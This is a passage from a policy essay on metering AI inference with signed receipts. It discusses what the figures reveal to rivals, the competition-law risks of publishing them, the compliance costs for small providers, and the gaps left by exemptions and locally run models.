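A rival can estimate the provider's capacity from the times on its receipts. By running Maverick on the same type of server, the rival might find that one server can answer 20 such requests a second. If the provider never issues more than 160 receipts a second, it probably has eight servers, or 64 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, those chips cost the provider $3,072 a day. That leaves $128 of its daily revenue for everything else, so the rival knows that the provider can't afford to match a price cut of 5 per cent. The rival also knows when the servers are full, and can approach the provider's customers when their answers are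 slow.

If each customer has its own configuration hash, a rival can count each app's receipts and easily identify large customers. An app with 2 million receipts a day brings in a fifth of the provider's revenue, so the rival has reason to try to win over its owner. When several providers publish receipts, anyone can calculate their market shares and see which provider gained the customers that another lost.

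For a closed model, the receipts may also reveal its size. If they list both FLOP and tokens, the rival can reverse the usual estimate:

active parameters ≈ 3.4 × 10^13 / (2 × 1,000) = 17 billion

Chip-seconds reveal less, because they give the rival only an upper limit on the number of active parameters. At an H100's full speed, 0.55 chip-seconds would be enough for a model with 275 billion. Peak memory, which Tsyrulnikov's format includes, reveals more. A reading of 417 gigabytes would suggest a model with roughly 400 billion parameters at 8 bits.

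### What the cloud company sees first

If the example provider rents another 16 chips, its cloud company learns of the growth that day, without waiting for published figures. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that cloud companies already collect customer data for purposes that include marketing. A cloud company with its own model service could see that a competitor's launch was succeeding and cut its own prices before anyone else noticed.

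Metering would increase this advantage if it required cloud companies to measure their customers' work more closely. The rules should therefore keep the records away from staff who set prices or sell models. The EU's competition guidelines similarly suggest that a trustee or a "clean team" (a small group with restricted access) handle sensitive data that rivals need to share, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines*.

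### Who needs the figures

Publication can also help people outside the industry. Customers could compare providers, researchers could measure how fast people adopt AI, and regulators wouldn't have to rely on company announcements. But these groups need different figures:

| Reader | Useful figures | How recent | Must they be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Share of requests that the requested model answered, at which precision | Current | Yes, but percentages are enough |
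| Researcher | Tokens by type of model and use | A few months old | Yes, but companies can be combined |
| Regulator | Exact totals for each company | Current | No |

None of them needs the public to see yesterday's total for a named company. Public totals do make it harder than confidential ones for a company to give investors one figure and the regulator another, but publishing them some months late would preserve most of that advantage.

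### Usage figures that are already public

OpenRouter, the routing company, publishes rankings of models by the number of tokens it handles. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion of these tokens. They report that OpenRouter serves over 5 million developers and connects them to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, published the study.

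Outsiders already use the rankings to follow market share. The investor Tunguz used weekly totals to show how DeepSeek lost its early lead among open models to MiniMax and Kimi in late 2025 and early 2026.

However, the rankings cover only requests that pass through OpenRouter. Google said on its *Q4 earnings call* that its own models processed over 10 billion tokens a minute for customers who use its API directly. At that rate, Google would process 100 trillion tokens in a week, and in one minute it would handle as many tokens as the example provider does in a day.

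Google has announced that its products together process more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that this total mostly reflects computing effort, not how much people use the products. For example, hidden reasoning tokens can raise the total even if the number of users stays the same.

Companies also choose different measures. Google counted nearly 350 customers that each process more than 100 billion tokens, while Microsoft counted over 250 that it expected to each process more than a trillion tokens a year. The Google statement that Tunguz quotes gives no period. Tunguz treats Microsoft's threshold as ten times higher, but the two would be almost the same if Google's figure were monthly.

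Outsiders can't recount any of these tokens. Each provider can check OpenRouter's figure for the requests that provider received, but no second record exists for checking Google's total. Revenue is easier to check because auditors examine a company's annual accounts, but it can't be converted into a token count. Google Cloud's revenue grew 82 per cent in a year, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, but that revenue includes services unrelated to AI models.

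Receipts would let an auditor add up signed records instead of accepting an announced total, but they wouldn't show that the demand was real. The example provider could use its spare capacity of about 44 requests a second to answer its own questions, which would generate valid receipts and raise its total by up to 38 per cent.

### When openness helps rivals coordinate

Publishing business data can harm the customers it is meant to help. Danish authorities once published individual companies' prices for ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to increase competition. Average prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year. According to the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a later academic analysis concluded that publication had probably weakened competition, and Denmark dropped the requirement.

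Sales volumes can have a similar effect. Suppose three providers keep their prices high without a formal agreement, and one secretly offers a discount to win a large customer. The other two might normally take months to find out. With daily receipts, they would see that provider's volume jump the next morning and could cut their own prices at once, so the discount would hardly be worth offering. The OECD paper cites a theoretical model in which even combined sales figures support near-perfect collusion, provided companies can infer one another's behaviour from them.

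The danger is greatest when a few companies sell similar products, demand is stable and new competitors can't easily enter. Parts of the AI market fit this description better than others. Companies that host Maverick sell nearly the same product, but a newcomer can download the weights and rent chips. The most advanced closed models come from a few developers and are very expensive to build, but they differ from one another, and demand for them is growing fast.

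In the European Union, competitors can break the law by exchanging sensitive information even if they never agree on prices. *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note the EU wrote for the OECD, counts costs, capacity and production as sensitive. Making the information public doesn't remove the legal risk. Exchanges are exempt if a law requires them, but not if authorities merely encourage them. Providers that agreed among themselves to publish daily receipts could therefore break the law, unless a law ordered them to publish those receipts. Even then, they should publish no more detail than that law demands.

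A current US case shows how much rivals can learn from anonymous figures. The government sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat processors and sold them detailed reports on their industry. According to the complaint in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), processors could forecast their competitors' output even though Agri Stats masked some of the data. The government also objects to the company's audits, because rivals coordinate more easily when they trust one another's figures. Signed receipts would presumably increase that trust.

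### Delay, aggregation and an intermediary

The proposed Agri Stats settlement, filed in May 2026, uses the three usual remedies. It requires court approval and includes no admission of wrongdoing.

**Delay.** The data in a report must be at least 45 days old on average, so February's figures can't appear before April. The right delay depends on the market. The US Department of Justice's proposed settlement over rental pricing software would require some data to be at least 12 months old. European guidelines used to treat individual companies' data as historic after a year, but the threshold now depends on how often companies negotiate prices and how long contracts last. By this standard, last quarter's token counts might soon be harmless if prices change every few weeks, while plans for a new data centre would remain sensitive for much longer.

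In most Agri Stats reports, each combined figure must cover at least three processors, and none may account for more than 70 per cent of the data. Aggregation works less well when there are few companies. Suppose three providers handle 70, 20 and 10 billion tokens a day and publish only the total. The smallest provider can subtract its own 10 billion and conclude that the largest handles at least 45 billion of the remaining 90.

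An independent intermediary can collect each company's figures and publish only the combined result. But Agri Stats was an intermediary, and according to the complaint, it helped processors raise prices. The settlement therefore requires Agri Stats to pay for a monitor and to sell its reports to meat buyers and other outsiders too.

An agreement to slow AI development would deliberately produce some of the effects that competition law tries to prevent. The Agri Stats complaint quotes the former head of a chicken company, who told investors in 2009 that the data showed "nobody's going to ramp up". AI companies in a slowdown would want the same assurance about one another, and the regular disclosures in Dean and Larsen's plan could provide it.

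Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that US officials doubt AI companies need an exemption from competition law to work together on safety. It suggests a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks as a model. But that policy covers technical data, and the article acknowledges it may not settle whether rivals can coordinate the pace of development. Governments that want companies to publish usage figures should probably require it by law instead of encouraging a voluntary scheme.

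The US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on possible new ones in February 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) argues that this uncertainty hurts start-ups most, because they can't afford a legal analysis of every collaboration. The firm invests in start-ups, but its argument about fixed legal costs also applies to metering.

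### The cost for small and large providers

Storing receipts costs almost nothing, but engineers and auditors can be expensive. Suppose every provider needs one engineer to maintain the system and an outside audit each year, which together cost $300,000 (an invented figure). The storage costs below use Cankaya and colleagues' disk price.

| | Example provider | Provider 1,000 times as large |
|---|---|---|
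| Yearly revenue | $1.17 million | $1.17 billion |
| Engineer and audit | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Share of revenue | 26% | 0.03% |
| Disks for a year's receipts | About €20 | About €20,000 |

The large provider would probably need a more complicated system, but even one that cost ten times as much would take only 0.3 per cent of its revenue. The example provider would have to pay $822 a day but has only $128 left after paying for its chips.

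Random checks also favour large companies, because a small provider needs about as many checks as a large one. This matters most when each check requires a costly cryptographic proof. Sealed hardware is fairer in this respect, because the extra capacity it needs grows with the size of the service.

Governments could reduce the burden on small companies by funding shared software and audits with a charge on tokens. At a tenth of a cent per million tokens, the example provider would pay about $3,650 a year and the larger one $3.65 million. A public body could then choose the auditors, so they wouldn't depend on the companies they examine.

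### What a threshold misses

A simpler solution is to exempt small providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* aims its proposals at customers whose computing costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and says this narrow scope should limit the harm to competition.

Suppose a market has five providers that each handle 2 trillion tokens a day and 100 that each handle 10 billion. Exempting providers that handle fewer than 100 billion tokens a day would save the 100 small ones $30 million a year, and the receipts would still cover 91 per cent of the tokens. A regulator that wants to measure total AI use could estimate the rest from a survey.

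The same threshold seems much worse for a regulator trying to find misuse. Anyone who wants to avoid leaving a record can use one of the 100 exempt providers, so the missing 9 per cent may contain most of the cases the regulator is looking for. A large provider could also split its business among subsidiaries that each stay below the limit, unless the rules count them together. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that AI work may also move to countries with weaker oversight, and therefore calls for several countries to adopt the rules together.

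A compromise would be to require receipts from all providers but audits only from large ones. Customers of small providers could then check their own requests, and a regulator that suspected a company would have signed records to examine. This would work only if small providers could get the receipt software cheaply.

### Models on people's own machines

Some AI use has no provider because the user runs the model themselves. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The user could sign their own receipts, but they could just as easily delete them or change the software that writes them. A law to prevent such tampering would have to control what people run on their own computers, and would still miss copies of the software that people had already downloaded.

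A company that runs Maverick for its own staff is easier to observe if it rents its chips than if it owns them, because the cloud provider still has a record of the rental.

A single home computer generates few tokens compared with a provider, but many together can match one. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a graphics card could generate 4.3 million tokens a day, so about 700 cards running nonstop would match the example provider's output. So would a million people generating 3,000 tokens a day each. Open models still accounted for only a fraction of all inference when Tunguz studied the rankings, but metering could push more people towards them if it made hosted models more expensive or less private. A treaty that covers only clusters of thousands of chips doesn't need to count home computers, but researchers will underestimate how much people use AI if they rely on receipts alone.
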